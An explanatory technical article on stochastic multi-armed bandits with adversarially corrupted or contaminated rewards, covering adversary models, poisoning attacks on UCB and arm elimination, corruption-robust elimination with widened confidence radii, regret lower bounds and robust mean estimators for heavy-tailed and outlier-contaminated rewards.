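# Bandit learning with corrupted rewards, and how to adapt when the amount of corruption is unknown

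## The bandit problem and the ways its rewards can be corrupted

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice with limited feedback. A learner (in practice, an algorithm) has T rounds and K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward, so it has to try arms that may turn out to be poor in order to learn about them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each round is a patient. Websites now use the same model to choose advertisements and page designs.

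In many of these settings, some of the rewards the learner receives are false. The theory of corrupted bandits is about how much harm a given amount of corruption can do and how a learner can limit that harm, including when the amount is unknown in advance.

### Regret and its usual size

In the stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know, and each pull yields an independent draw from it. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) restricts rewards to between 0 and 1 for simplicity, and much of the work on corruption does the same.

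Suppose a website has two advertisements, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. Visitors click on the first with probability 0.6 and on the second with probability 0.4 (real click rates are far lower, but these numbers are easy to work with). The means of the two arms are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap Δ of the second arm is 0.2. Each pull of the second arm loses 0.2 clicks on average. Regret adds up these losses:

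$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mu^*-\mu(a_t)\bigr)=\sum_{a}\Delta(a)\,N_a(T),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best mean, $a_t$ the arm pulled in round t, and $N_a(T)$ the number of times the learner pulls arm a. A learner that alternates between the two ads for 10,000 rounds has a regret of 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000. To keep regret low is to pull the bad arms seldom.

Strictly speaking, this is the pseudo-regret, because it compares means. The realized regret compares the total rewards actually drawn, and chance alone moves it by order √T. Both appear in the corruption literature. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, show how to turn a high-probability bound on the pseudo-regret into a bound on the realized regret that is larger by a logarithmic factor.

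Regret is usually compared with two rates. The first is for fixed gaps, where the best possible regret grows like log T divided by the gap, summed over the bad arms. Lai and Robbins proved this lower bound in 1985. With two ads and 10,000 rounds, log T / Δ is 9.2 / 0.2 = 46, ignoring constants. This rate grows as the gap shrinks, but the regret can't exceed ΔT because each round loses at most Δ. The two effects balance at a gap of about √(K/T), which here is 0.014. The regret at that gap is the second rate, the worst case over all gaps, and is of order √(KT), here about 141. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) uses both rates as standards of optimality for a bandit algorithm.

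### Three ways to choose an arm

Arm elimination pulls all remaining arms in rotation and permanently drops those whose rewards are too low. After N pulls of an arm, its average reward is, with high probability, within a confidence radius of its true mean. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) sets this radius to √(2 log T / N) and drops an arm when its average plus its radius is no higher than the best arm's average minus the best arm's radius. The averages of the two ads settle about 0.2 apart, so the second ad is dropped when the radius shrinks to about 0.1, which takes about 1,840 pulls of each ad. The regret is then about 368, or eight times log T / Δ. In general, the method's regret matches the log T / Δ rate up to a constant factor, and is √(KT log T) in the worst case.

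UCB, short for upper confidence bound, never eliminates an arm. In round t it pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward plus a bonus of √(α log t / (2N)), where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled and α is above 2. An arm can score well because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it. The bonus of a neglected arm grows with log t until the arm is pulled again. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi limits the regret to 2α log T / Δ plus a constant for each bad arm. Neither UCB nor arm elimination uses randomness, so anyone who knows the past rewards can work out which arm comes next.

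EXP3 keeps a weight for every arm, pulls each arm at random with a probability based on its weight, and then updates the weights exponentially using estimated rewards. It receives only one reward per round but needs an estimate for all K arms, so it divides the observed reward by the probability of the arm it pulled and enters zero for the rest. These estimates are correct on average. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives its worst-case regret as of order √(TK log K). This bound holds even if an opponent sets new rewards every round, with regret measured against the single arm that did best on those rewards. However, EXP3 has no guarantee of the log T / Δ kind when the rewards are stochastic.

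### Where false rewards come from

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, use click fraud as a motivating example. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain ad but never clicks on it, which makes the ad look unpopular and helps a competitor's ad. Fake reviews distort recommendation systems in a similar way. Human feedback can also be unreliable without malice. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, cite estimates that 2 to 30 percent of participants on the crowdsourcing site MTurk give low-quality answers even after screening for fraud.

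The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models and other systems on people's comparisons of two outputs. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, limit how far each source of labels may deviate in total from an ideal judge over training. This limit closely resembles the corruption level C, defined next, and like C it adds a term to the regret that no algorithm can avoid.

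### The order of moves

The clean reward is the one drawn from the arm's distribution, and the observed reward is the one the learner sees. Three models of how corruption makes the two differ dominate the literature, and they are distinguished mainly by the order in which the learner and the adversary act.

| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary | Contamination fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The learner fixes a probability for each arm | The learner pulls an arm | The learner pulls an arm |
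| Second | Every arm produces a clean reward | The pulled arm produces a clean reward | The pulled arm produces a clean reward |
| Third | The adversary sets the observed rewards of all arms | The adversary sees the arm and its clean reward, and sets the observed reward | An adversary or a random mechanism may replace the reward with any number |
| Fourth | The learner draws its arm and sees that arm's observed reward | The learner sees the observed reward | The learner sees the result |
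| Limit | Total size of the changes, C | Total size of the changes, C | Share of replaced rewards, ε |

The weak adversary comes from Lykouris and colleagues. It is weak in one respect only. It knows all earlier rewards and pulls, the clean rewards of the current round and even the learner's current probabilities; what it does not know is how the draw will fall. With $r_t(a)$ for the clean and $\tilde r_t(a)$ for the observed reward of arm a, its corruption level is

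$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\bigl|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\bigr|.$$

Each round counts its largest change, so falsifying both ads in the same round costs no more than falsifying one.

The strong adversary waits until it has seen the pull. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, count only the change to the pulled arm:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl|\tilde r_t(a_t)-r_t(a_t)\bigr|.$$

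Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, make the same distinction between weak and strong adversaries, but the terms vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and reserve "weak" for one that ignores the learner's behaviour altogether. They also use "corruption" for what the weak adversary does and "attack" for what the strong one does.

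A strong adversary is the greater threat because it gets more out of each unit of corruption, even though the second sum can never exceed the first for the same run of play. Suppose a randomizing learner has estimated that the first ad is bad and now shows it in one round out of fifty. To keep the ad looking bad, an adversary turns two thirds of the ad's clicks into non-clicks, which lowers the ad's apparent mean from 0.6 to 0.2. Over the next 1,000 rounds, the weak adversary has to do this in every round because it cannot tell when the ad will appear, so it uses about 400 units of corruption. The strong adversary acts only in the twenty or so rounds in which the ad appears, and uses about 8. This advantage disappears against UCB or arm elimination, because a weak adversary can also predict which arm they will choose next.

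The contamination model limits how many rewards are false but not how large they can be. Niss and Tewari allow an adversary that knows all past and future clean rewards and sees each pull before it acts. At every moment, however, at most a fraction ε of the rewards seen so far from each arm may be false. With ε = 0.05, an arm's first nineteen rewards must all be clean. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) replace the adversary with random corruption. After each pull, independently with probability ε, the observed value comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution H instead of the arm's own distribution P, so observations follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH. Their motivating case is a beekeeper who compares mite treatments by counting dead mites by hand. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with mean 100, their standard deviation would be 10, but the standard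 deviation in the published data is more than 200.

C is not a useful measure here. If one of a hundred rewards is replaced with a value of one million, only 1 percent of the rewards are contaminated, but C grows by about a million and the plain average shifts by about ten thousand. Learners in this model need estimates that resist outliers, such as the median.

### Which rewards count

Regret can be defined using either the clean rewards or the observed ones. In click fraud the clean rewards matter, because the site wants genuine visitors to click. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, points out that the observed rewards can matter instead, when the corruption changes the outcome itself and not just the report of it. Lykouris and colleagues mention a case that seems to be of this kind, in which construction work next door makes a restaurant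 worse for a while and diners really do have a worse evening.

Under the weak adversary, regret on the clean rewards and regret on the observed rewards differ by at most 2C, as Ito notes. Regret is the best arm's total reward minus the learner's, and corruption can shift each total by at most C. EXP3's guarantee holds for any rewards an opponent sets, including the observed ones, so adding 2C gives a guarantee on clean rewards of order √(TK log K) + C. EXP3 does not need to know C for this, but it still cannot achieve the log T / Δ rate.

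The argument fails against a strong adversary. The budget then covers only the pulled arm, so it doesn't limit how much the best arm's reward could be corrupted in rounds when the learner doesn't pull it. With unbounded contamination, regret on observed rewards may be undefined, because the mixture (1 − ε)P + εH may not have a mean. Basu and colleagues therefore measure regret on clean rewards, as do Niss and Tewari.

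### When a fixed share of the rewards is false

If a fixed percentage of rewards is false, any bound that contains C as an added term can be linear in T. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 5 percent of them are false, C can be as large as 0.05T, which is 500 for 10,000 rounds and 50,000 for a million. The loss per round that the bound permits then stays at 0.05 however long the learner plays. For the bound to be sublinear, C has to grow more slowly than T, so the share of false rewards must shrink as T grows. A budget of C = √T allows 1 percent of the rewards to be completely false over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.1 percent over a million.

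A constant share of corrupted rewards does less harm when it is spread evenly and is small relative to the gaps. Under the restriction of Niss and Tewari, 5 percent contamination with values between 0 and 1 can move each ad's apparent mean by at most 0.05. The first ad then looks no worse than 0.55 and the second no better than 0.45, so the first ad still ranks higher. Over a million rounds, arm elimination needs about 11,000 pulls of each ad to detect an apparent gap of 0.1, for a regret near 2,200, even though C may be 50,000. Corruption concentrated at the start can do much more harm. If an adversary turned the first ad's earliest 415 or so clicks into non-clicks, arm elimination would drop the better ad after roughly 700 pulls and lose about 200,000 clicks over the remaining rounds.

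Niss and Tewari's simulations, which used five arms and 1,000 rounds, support this. When the false rewards were clustered at the beginning, every algorithm they tried did badly, including their own robust ones.

Once ε is comparable to the gap, an adversary can hide which arm is better even if the corruption is spread evenly. With 10 percent corruption, it can make both ads appear to have a mean reward of 0.5, and no amount of data will separate them. Niss and Tewari give a one-sided version of this example, in which two arms' means differ by ε and the adversary raises only the worse arm's rewards. A similar threshold exists when outliers are unbounded. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) finds that for Gaussian rewards, logarithmic regret is possible only if the gaps exceed a value that depends on ε.

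However, failing to separate two arms adds regret only in proportion to the gap between them, and contamination can confuse only arms whose gaps are small. For larger ε, Niss and Tewari therefore obtain regret of order √(KT) plus a term proportional to εT, up to logarithmic factors. They consider the linear term tolerable as long as ε is not very large.

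## Known corruption level: wider confidence intervals and the cost no algorithm avoids

A few false rewards at the start can make the standard algorithms fail, as with the two ads. A learner that knows the corruption level C can protect itself by relying less on its early averages.

### How cheaply an adversary can defeat the standard algorithms

Suppose two arms have means of 0.9 and 0.7, every reward is 0 or 1, and T is 1,000,000. After n pulls of each arm, plain arm elimination uses a confidence radius of √(L/n) and drops any arm whose average is more than two radii below the best average. Here L = log(2KT/δ), where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. Setting δ = K/T gives L = log(2T²) ≈ 28.3.

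If the adversary turns every 1 from the better arm into a 0, the observed averages are 0 and about 0.7. After 231 pulls of each arm, the two confidence radii add up to 0.7, and the learner permanently drops the better arm. It then loses 0.2 in each of the roughly 999,500 remaining rounds, for a regret just under 200,000. The adversary uses only about 208 units of corruption, because a tenth of the better arm's rewards were already 0. If it also turns the worse arm's zeros into ones, the learner drops the better arm after 113 pulls of each arm, and the adversary uses about 136 units.

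An adversary needs the least corruption if it attacks at the very beginning. To reverse the ranking, it has to shift the averages by the gap plus two radii, and the corruption needed to shift an average grows with the number of rewards already in it. If the adversary waits until each arm has 1,000 pulls, reversing the ranking takes about 537 units of corruption.

UCB is harder to mislead permanently because it never eliminates an arm, but this adds little protection. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) constructs attacks on UCB and on ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the highest average and occasionally pulls a random one. The adversary picks a bad arm as its target and never changes that arm's rewards. Whenever the learner pulls a different arm, the adversary lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average a set margin below the target's.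 It doesn't need to know the true means because it can estimate them from the clean rewards it intercepts. With a corruption budget of order log T, it makes the learner pull the target in all but order log T rounds. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a far larger budget, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round, and the adversary would have to corrupt the reward each time.

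Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended this to every algorithm whose regret on clean rewards is of order log T, even when the adversary doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. To the learner, the falsified rewards look like those of an ordinary stochastic bandit in which the target is the best arm. The learner's regret guarantee then limits the pulls of all other arms to order log T, and the adversary alters rewards only on those pulls. The adversary therefore needs little corruption to attack an algorithm that settles quickly on clean rewards.

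Whether log T is the smallest sufficient budget depends on the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that UCB's regret stays sublinear when the budget is of smaller order than log T. Once t is large enough, UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has seen, and a smaller budget cannot spoil that many observations. For unbounded rewards, Zuo (2020) showed in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that a budget of order √(log T) is enough, and that no attack on UCB can do much better. The attacker can give each competing arm one false reward so low that it outweighs the largest bonus the arm will receive before round T.

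All these attackers are strong adversaries. A weak adversary can carry out the same attacks on UCB and arm elimination because it can predict their pulls, but Liu and Shroff's result does not extend to a weak adversary facing a randomized learner.

### Widening the interval

Since the attacks work by exploiting small samples, the repair is to make the learner wait until C is small compared with the number of pulls. Lykouris and colleagues add a second term to the confidence radius:

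$$w(n)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}.$$

The first term accounts for chance, and the second accounts for the adversary, whose changes of total size C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. The second term is much larger at first but shrinks faster. With C = 1,000 and the numbers above, the two terms are equal at about 35,000 pulls.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting algorithm SE-WR, for successive elimination with wide confidence radius. It pulls each remaining arm once per pass, so that all of them have the same n, and drops arm a when

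$$\tilde\mu(a)<\max_b\tilde\mu(b)-2w(n).$$

Here, $\tilde\mu(a)$ is the average of the observed rewards of arm $a$, $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average of the clean rewards from the same pulls, and $\mu(a)$ is the true mean. The proof must show that the algorithm keeps the best arm $a^*$ and eventually eliminates any worse arm.

The first step deals with chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded draws can stray from its mean. For one arm and one value of n, it gives

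$$|\hat\mu(a)-\mu(a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ/(KT). There are K arms and at most T values of n, so all KT statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The adversary can influence how often the learner pulls an arm, but this doesn't help it, because the inequalities cover every possible count.

Corruption adds at most C/n to the error. The observed average of every arm therefore satisfies $|\tilde\mu(a)-\mu(a)|\le w(n)$ throughout the run.

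It follows that the best arm survives. For any other arm a,

$$\tilde\mu(a)-\tilde\mu(a^*)\le\bigl(\mu(a)+w(n)\bigr)-\bigl(\mu(a^*)-w(n)\bigr)\le 2w(n),$$

because $\mu(a)\le\mu(a^*)$. No arm's observed average can get more than 2w(n) above that of the best arm, and the rule drops an arm only when that happens.

The same bound shows when a worse arm goes. If its gap is Δ, then

$$\tilde\mu(a^*)-\tilde\mu(a)\ge\Delta-2w(n).$$

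The right-hand side is larger than 2w(n) as soon as w(n) < Δ/4. For this it is enough that each of the two terms of w(n) is below Δ/8. The chance term gets there after 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls and the corruption term after 8C/Δ pulls. The learner has therefore dropped the arm by the time it has made

$$\frac{64\log(2KT/\delta)}{\Delta^2}+\frac{8C}{\Delta}$$

pulls of it. The argument uses nothing about the adversary except that the changes to the rewards the learner saw add up to at most C. It holds against weak and strong adversaries alike.

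In the example with C = 1,000, 2w(n) stays above 1 for roughly the first 2,500 pulls of each arm. The averages of the two arms can differ by at most 1, so SE-WR can't drop either arm before then. By that time, an adversary that zeroes the first 231 rewards of the better arm has lowered that arm's average only from 0.9 to about 0.82, which is still the higher of the two.

### What the extra caution costs

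Each pull of a worse arm loses Δ. Multiplying the number of pulls by Δ and adding up over the arms gives the regret bound of Wang and colleagues, with δ = K/T:

$$R_T=O\Bigl(\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}+KC\Bigr).$$

The confidence intervals can fail with probability K/T. A failure adds at most T to the regret, so failures add at most K to the expected regret.

Lykouris and colleagues proved a weaker bound for the same algorithm, a sum of (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ over the worse arms. The bounds differ because of how they count the pulls n of each arm. Making C/n small compared with Δ only requires n to be a multiple of C/Δ, but they allow for a multiple of C/Δ² in their proof. They remark later in the same paper that C can replace C/Δ in this bound. The improvement is largest for arms with small gaps. For an arm with Δ = 0.01, when C = 1,000, the corruption term falls from order 100,000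 to order 1,000.

For the two arms with a gap of 0.2, the formula with constants 64 and 8 allows about 85,300 pulls of the worse arm, or a regret of about 17,100. The earlier count, with constants 36 and 6, allows about 175,500 pulls, or a regret of 35,100.

Both figures are overestimates, since solving w(n) = Δ/4 directly gives about 41,700 pulls and a regret of 8,350. Even this calculation assumes the worst random error and an adversary that uses its whole budget on each arm separately. If the averages are close to their expected values and the adversary uses all 1,000 units to lower the better arm's rewards, it can delay the elimination until about 23,100 pulls, for a regret of 4,600. The undefended learner has a regret of nearly 200,000 under an attack one fifth as large.

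### Guarantees that do not depend on the gap

A bound containing log T / Δ becomes useless as the gap Δ approaches zero. Wang and colleagues obtain bounds without Δ using SE-WR-Stop, which runs SE-WR until the remaining arms have reached a set number of pulls, then stops eliminating arms and pulls the remaining ones in rotation to the end.

To choose the stopping point, pick a threshold γ and stop after about log(KT/δ)/γ² + C/γ pulls of each arm. By then the learner has dropped every arm whose gap is well above γ, and those arms have cost at most order log(KT/δ)/γ + C each. The remaining arms have gaps of order γ at most, so they cost no more than order γT in total. Up to constants, the regret is at most

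$$\frac{K\log(KT/\delta)}{\gamma}+KC+\gamma T.$$

Setting γ = √(K log(KT/δ)/T) balances the first and last terms. Eliminations then stop after T/K + C√(T/(K log(KT/δ))) pulls, and the regret is of order √(KT log T) + KC.

The other version stops after (log(KT/δ) + C)/γ² pulls, which treats C as additional noise. The two terms to balance are then K(log(KT/δ) + C)/γ and γT. The best γ puts the stopping point at T/K pulls and gives regret of order √(KT(log T + C)).

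In the two-arm example with C = 1,000, ignoring constants, the additive bound is about 7,300 and the multiplicative bound is about 45,000. The additive bound is better for any C between log T and T/K. The multiplicative bound is useful because it grows only with the square root of C, which helps when a master algorithm combines base learners that assume different corruption levels.

The stopping rule adds little, because SE-WR satisfies both bounds without it. The same division into large and small gaps applies, since an arm with a gap below γ adds at most γ to the regret per round. Stopping can even be harmful. Wang and colleagues ran simulations over 200,000 rounds with ten arms, whose means fell from 0.9 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. On clean rewards, the two stopping versions did worst among the algorithms designed for a known budget, because they stopped while some slightly worse arms remained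 and then kept pulling those arms.

In the same simulations, the algorithms also faced the attack of Jun and colleagues, with budgets of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. UCB, plain elimination and a randomized algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues did poorly, while Wang and colleagues report sublinear regret for SE-WR. That result is hard to reconcile with the formula at the largest budget. Pulling ten arms equally for 200,000 rounds gives each arm 20,000 pulls. C/n is then still 0.45, and SE-WR drops an arm only if it trails by more than 0.9. The largest true gap is 0.45, and the adversary's whole budget can add only another 0.45. SE-WR should therefore drop nothing and have a regret of about 45,000, the same as choosing arms at random. The guarantee is not much help here, since KC is 90,000.

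### Why some cost is unavoidable

No algorithm can remove the corruption term entirely. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two arms that an adversary makes look identical. One arm always gives a reward of Δ and the other always gives 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In each of the first C/Δ rounds, the weak adversary lowers the good arm's reward to 0, which uses Δ of corruption per round and C in total.

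During these rounds the learner sees only zeros, so its choices cannot depend on which arm is good. Either arm could be the good one, and the expected numbers of bad pulls in these two cases add up to C/Δ. In at least one case, the learner therefore makes at least C/(2Δ) bad pulls in expectation. Each loses Δ, so the regret is at least C/2, regardless of the gap. This bound holds even if the learner knows C or the adversary's entire plan. With K arms of which one is good, the same reasoning gives (1 − 1/K)C.

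A strong adversary can hide the good arm for much longer, because it pays only when the learner pulls that arm. Its budget covers C/Δ pulls of the good arm, however many rounds those take. The proof of Wang and colleagues looks at the situation after (K/2)(C/Δ) rounds. At least half of the arms must then have had no more than C/Δ pulls each, since otherwise the total would be too high. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has still seen nothing but zeros. It has spent all but C/Δ of its rounds on worthless arms, and its regret is at least

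$$\Bigl(\frac K2-1\Bigr)\frac C\Delta\cdot\Delta=\Bigl(\frac K2-1\Bigr)C.$$

With ten arms and C = 1,000, this is 4,000, compared with 900 for the weak adversary. For two arms the formula gives zero, but the weak adversary's bound of C/2 still applies, because a strong adversary can produce the same observations with no more corruption. Wang and colleagues trace the bound of order KC to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which studies arms whose mean rewards are linear functions of known features.

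Wang and colleagues combine this lower bound with those for corruption-free learning. For T above KC, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT) + KC against a strong adversary. For fixed gaps, the limit is a sum of log T / Δ terms plus KC. SE-WR matches the fixed-gap limit up to constant factors and the √(KT) + KC limit up to a logarithmic factor.

Against a weak adversary, SE-WR's corruption term, KC, is a factor of K above the lower bound of order C. The extra factor arises because SE-WR's pulls are predictable, and a randomized algorithm can do better. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) reduces the corruption term to order C but adds a term that depends on the gaps and does not grow with T.

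### The price of logarithmic regret

The arguments above measure regret on clean rewards. They don't carry over to regret on observed rewards, because in the rounds where the adversary hides the good arm, every arm gives an observed reward of 0 and the learner loses nothing by choosing wrongly. Lykouris and colleagues prove a separate result for observed rewards. For every algorithm whose regret on clean rewards is at most of order log T / Δ, there is some corruption level C, between two chosen powers of T, at which an adversary can cause regret of order C with constant probability.

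The proof begins with an uncorrupted problem in which arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2, for a fixed Δ of at most 1/6. The algorithm's guarantee limits it to order log T / Δ² pulls of arm 1. The proof then divides the rounds between the two powers of T into blocks, each running from some round C to round 3C. There are order log T blocks, so at least one of them has at most a constant number of pulls of arm 1 in expectation.

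In the corrupted problem, arm 1 is the better arm, with mean 1/2 + Δ. For the first C rounds, the adversary makes its mean look like 1/2 − Δ. This uses at most C units of corruption, since the corruption in each round is at most 1. After that, all rewards are genuine, but only pulls of arm 1 could reveal the change, and the learner makes very few of them during the block. With constant probability, the learner continues to behave as it would in the uncorrupted problem.

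Relative to arm 1, the learner may gain about 1.1ΔC in the first C rounds, because arm 2 had higher observed rewards. It loses about 1.9ΔC over the 2C rounds of the block, and afterwards it can recover at most log T. The net regret is about 0.8ΔC, which is of order C because Δ is fixed.

EXP3's guarantee on observed rewards, which holds for any C, is consistent with this theorem because EXP3 does not guarantee logarithmic regret on clean rewards. An algorithm with that guarantee must go long periods with almost no pulls of arms that appear bad, and during such a period it cannot detect that one of them has become good.

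All of these limits assume that the learner cannot check a reward. Rangi and colleagues study learners that can see the clean reward in rounds they choose, for example through an audit. About log T checks are then enough to restore logarithmic regret, even against a strong adversary with an unlimited budget. With only B checks and a weak adversary, they obtain regret of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so corruption beyond about that level does not increase the bound further.

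### Assuming the wrong amount

SE-WR needs a value for C before the first round. The proofs hold for any value at least as large as the true one, so an operator who doesn't know C exactly can use an upper bound. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes the same for a more general model and warns that an overestimate can raise the regret bound.

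The table shows the size of this effect for the two arms with means 0.9 and 0.7. It gives the regret over a million rounds when no reward is false, and the amount of corruption that lets an adversary remove the better arm. The adversary turns that arm's early rewards into zeros and the other arm's into ones. The figures assume that the averages equal their expected values.

| Assumed C | Regret if nothing is corrupted | Corruption that removes the better arm |
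|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 | 140 |
| 100 | 920 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 23,700 | 25,900 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 124,000 |

On clean rewards, a learner that assumes a corruption level of 1,000 has six times the regret of one that assumes no corruption. If it assumes 50,000, the term C/n alone never falls below 0.1 during the run, so the learner never drops the worse arm. It alternates between the two arms until the end and does no better than choosing at random.

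The last column is more than twice the first in every row. The rule allows an error of C/n for each of the two arms, but both errors come out of the same corruption budget, so the better arm is safe from elimination up to twice the assumed level. Beyond that, SE-WR can drop the better arm and, like plain elimination, it never returns to an arm it has dropped. Each amount in the last column therefore produces a regret between about 180,000 and 200,000.

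Wang and colleagues consider a default corruption level of √(T/K) for learners that have no estimate of C. The corruption term KC is then √(KT), so the precaution adds no more regret than the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit. If the true C is at most of order √(T/K), the regret stays near √(KT). If C is larger, the regret can be linear in T. In the example, the default is about 700. An adversary with about 2,250 units, enough to falsify fewer than one reward in 400 over the whole run, can make the learner drop the better arm.

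## Unbounded rewards: robust averages and their confidence bounds

The C/n term works for rewards between 0 and 1 because an adversary needs many false rewards to move an average far. If rewards have no upper limit, a single false reward can do this. SE-WR could allow for a false reward of one million by assuming C = 1,000,000, but with a gap of 0.2 its guarantee would then permit 8C/Δ = 40 million pulls of the worse arm. The chance term of the radius also fails, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to bounded rewards.

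Very large rewards can be genuine or corrupted, and the two cases need different remedies. Genuine ones contribute to the arm's true mean, so a learner can't ignore them, but with enough data it will always find the better arm. Corrupted ones carry no information about the mean, and if they make up a fixed share of the rewards, the learner may be unable to tell which arm is better even with unlimited data.

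### Heavy tails: large rewards that are genuine

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are too common for bounds like Hoeffding's to hold. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) assumes only that the average of $|X|^{1+q}$ for a reward X is at most u, for some known u and some q between 0 and 1. The variance of the rewards is finite if q = 1 but may be infinite if q is smaller.

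The plain average performs badly here. If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives a confidence radius of σ/√(nδ), where δ is the probability of failure. In UCB, δ must shrink over time, for example as 1/t². With that choice, the radius at round 1,000 is 1,000σ/√n, compared with about 5σ/√n for Gaussian rewards.

The truncated mean sets rewards to zero if they exceed a threshold that rises as data accumulate:

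$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\,\mathbf 1\Bigl\{|X_i|\le\Bigl(\frac{u\,i}{\log(1/\delta)}\Bigr)^{\frac1{1+q}}\Bigr\},\qquad \text{radius}=4u^{\frac1{1+q}}\Bigl(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)^{\frac q{1+q}}.$$

For q = 1, u = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the tenth reward counts only if its size is below 0.85, and the ten-thousandth only if it is below 27. A low threshold biases the estimate by removing genuine rewards, while a high one lets a few large rewards dominate. The formula raises the threshold slowly enough to keep both errors within the radius.

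The median of means divides the rewards into about 8 log(1/δ) blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. Any one block average is too high by more than the radius with probability at most 1/4. The median is too high only if at least half of the blocks are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. If v is the average of $|X-\mu|^{1+q}$, the radius is

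$$(12v)^{\frac1{1+q}}\Bigl(\frac{16\log(e^{1/8}/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)^{\frac q{1+q}}.$$

This estimator depends only on how far rewards lie from their own mean. The truncated mean instead truncates rewards based on their distance from zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change which arm the learner picks.

Robust UCB is ordinary UCB with one of these estimates in place of the average and the matching radius, at δ = 1/t², as the bonus. With the truncated mean, its regret satisfies

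$$R_T\le\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Bigl(8\Bigl(\frac{4u}{\Delta(a)}\Bigr)^{1/q}\log T+5\Delta(a)\Bigr).$$

For q = 1 this has the usual log T / Δ rate, so a finite variance is enough to match the rate for bounded rewards. For q = 1/2 the rate is log T / Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the regret.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the gap. In their example with q = 1/2 and a gap of 0.2, the better arm gives a reward of 6.25 in 6.4 percent of pulls, and the worse arm gives the same reward in 3.2 percent. All other rewards are zero. At a gap of 0.02, the nonzero reward is 625, and even the better arm gives it only about once in 16,000 pulls. The learner has to wait for these rare rewards because only their frequency distinguishes the arms. The worst-case regret over all gaps also rises, from order √T to order $T^{1/(1+q)}$. For a million rounds and q = 1/2, that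 is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Robust UCB requires q and the moment bound in advance. *Bandit algorithms* (2020) describes an alternative, R-UCB-G, which also truncates rewards but widens its confidence bounds by a slowly growing function of time. It doesn't need a moment bound, and its regret grows slightly faster than log T.

Neither estimator withstands a fixed share of outliers. With the settings above, an adversary that sets 5 percent of the rewards just below the truncation threshold shifts the truncated mean by about 0.9 after 10,000 rewards and by about 9 after a million. The median of means uses 111 blocks at this δ, so 56 huge outliers in different blocks can shift it by any amount, however many rewards there are.

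### Outliers and the bias that no amount of data removes

The random contamination in the beekeeper example follows a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Under this model, contamination can shift the mean of the observations by any amount, but it can shift the median by only a limited amount.

To push the median up as far as possible, the adversary makes every false reward enormous. Half of all observations must lie below the observed median x, and all of those are clean, so (1 − ε)F(x) = 1/2, where F is the distribution function of the clean rewards. The observed median is therefore the clean quantile at 1/(2(1 − ε)). Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, prove that no contamination can move it further. For a Gaussian with unit variance and 5 percent contamination, the quantile is at 0.526 and the shift is

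$$\Phi^{-1}\Bigl(\frac{1}{2\times0.95}\Bigr)\approx0.066,$$

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

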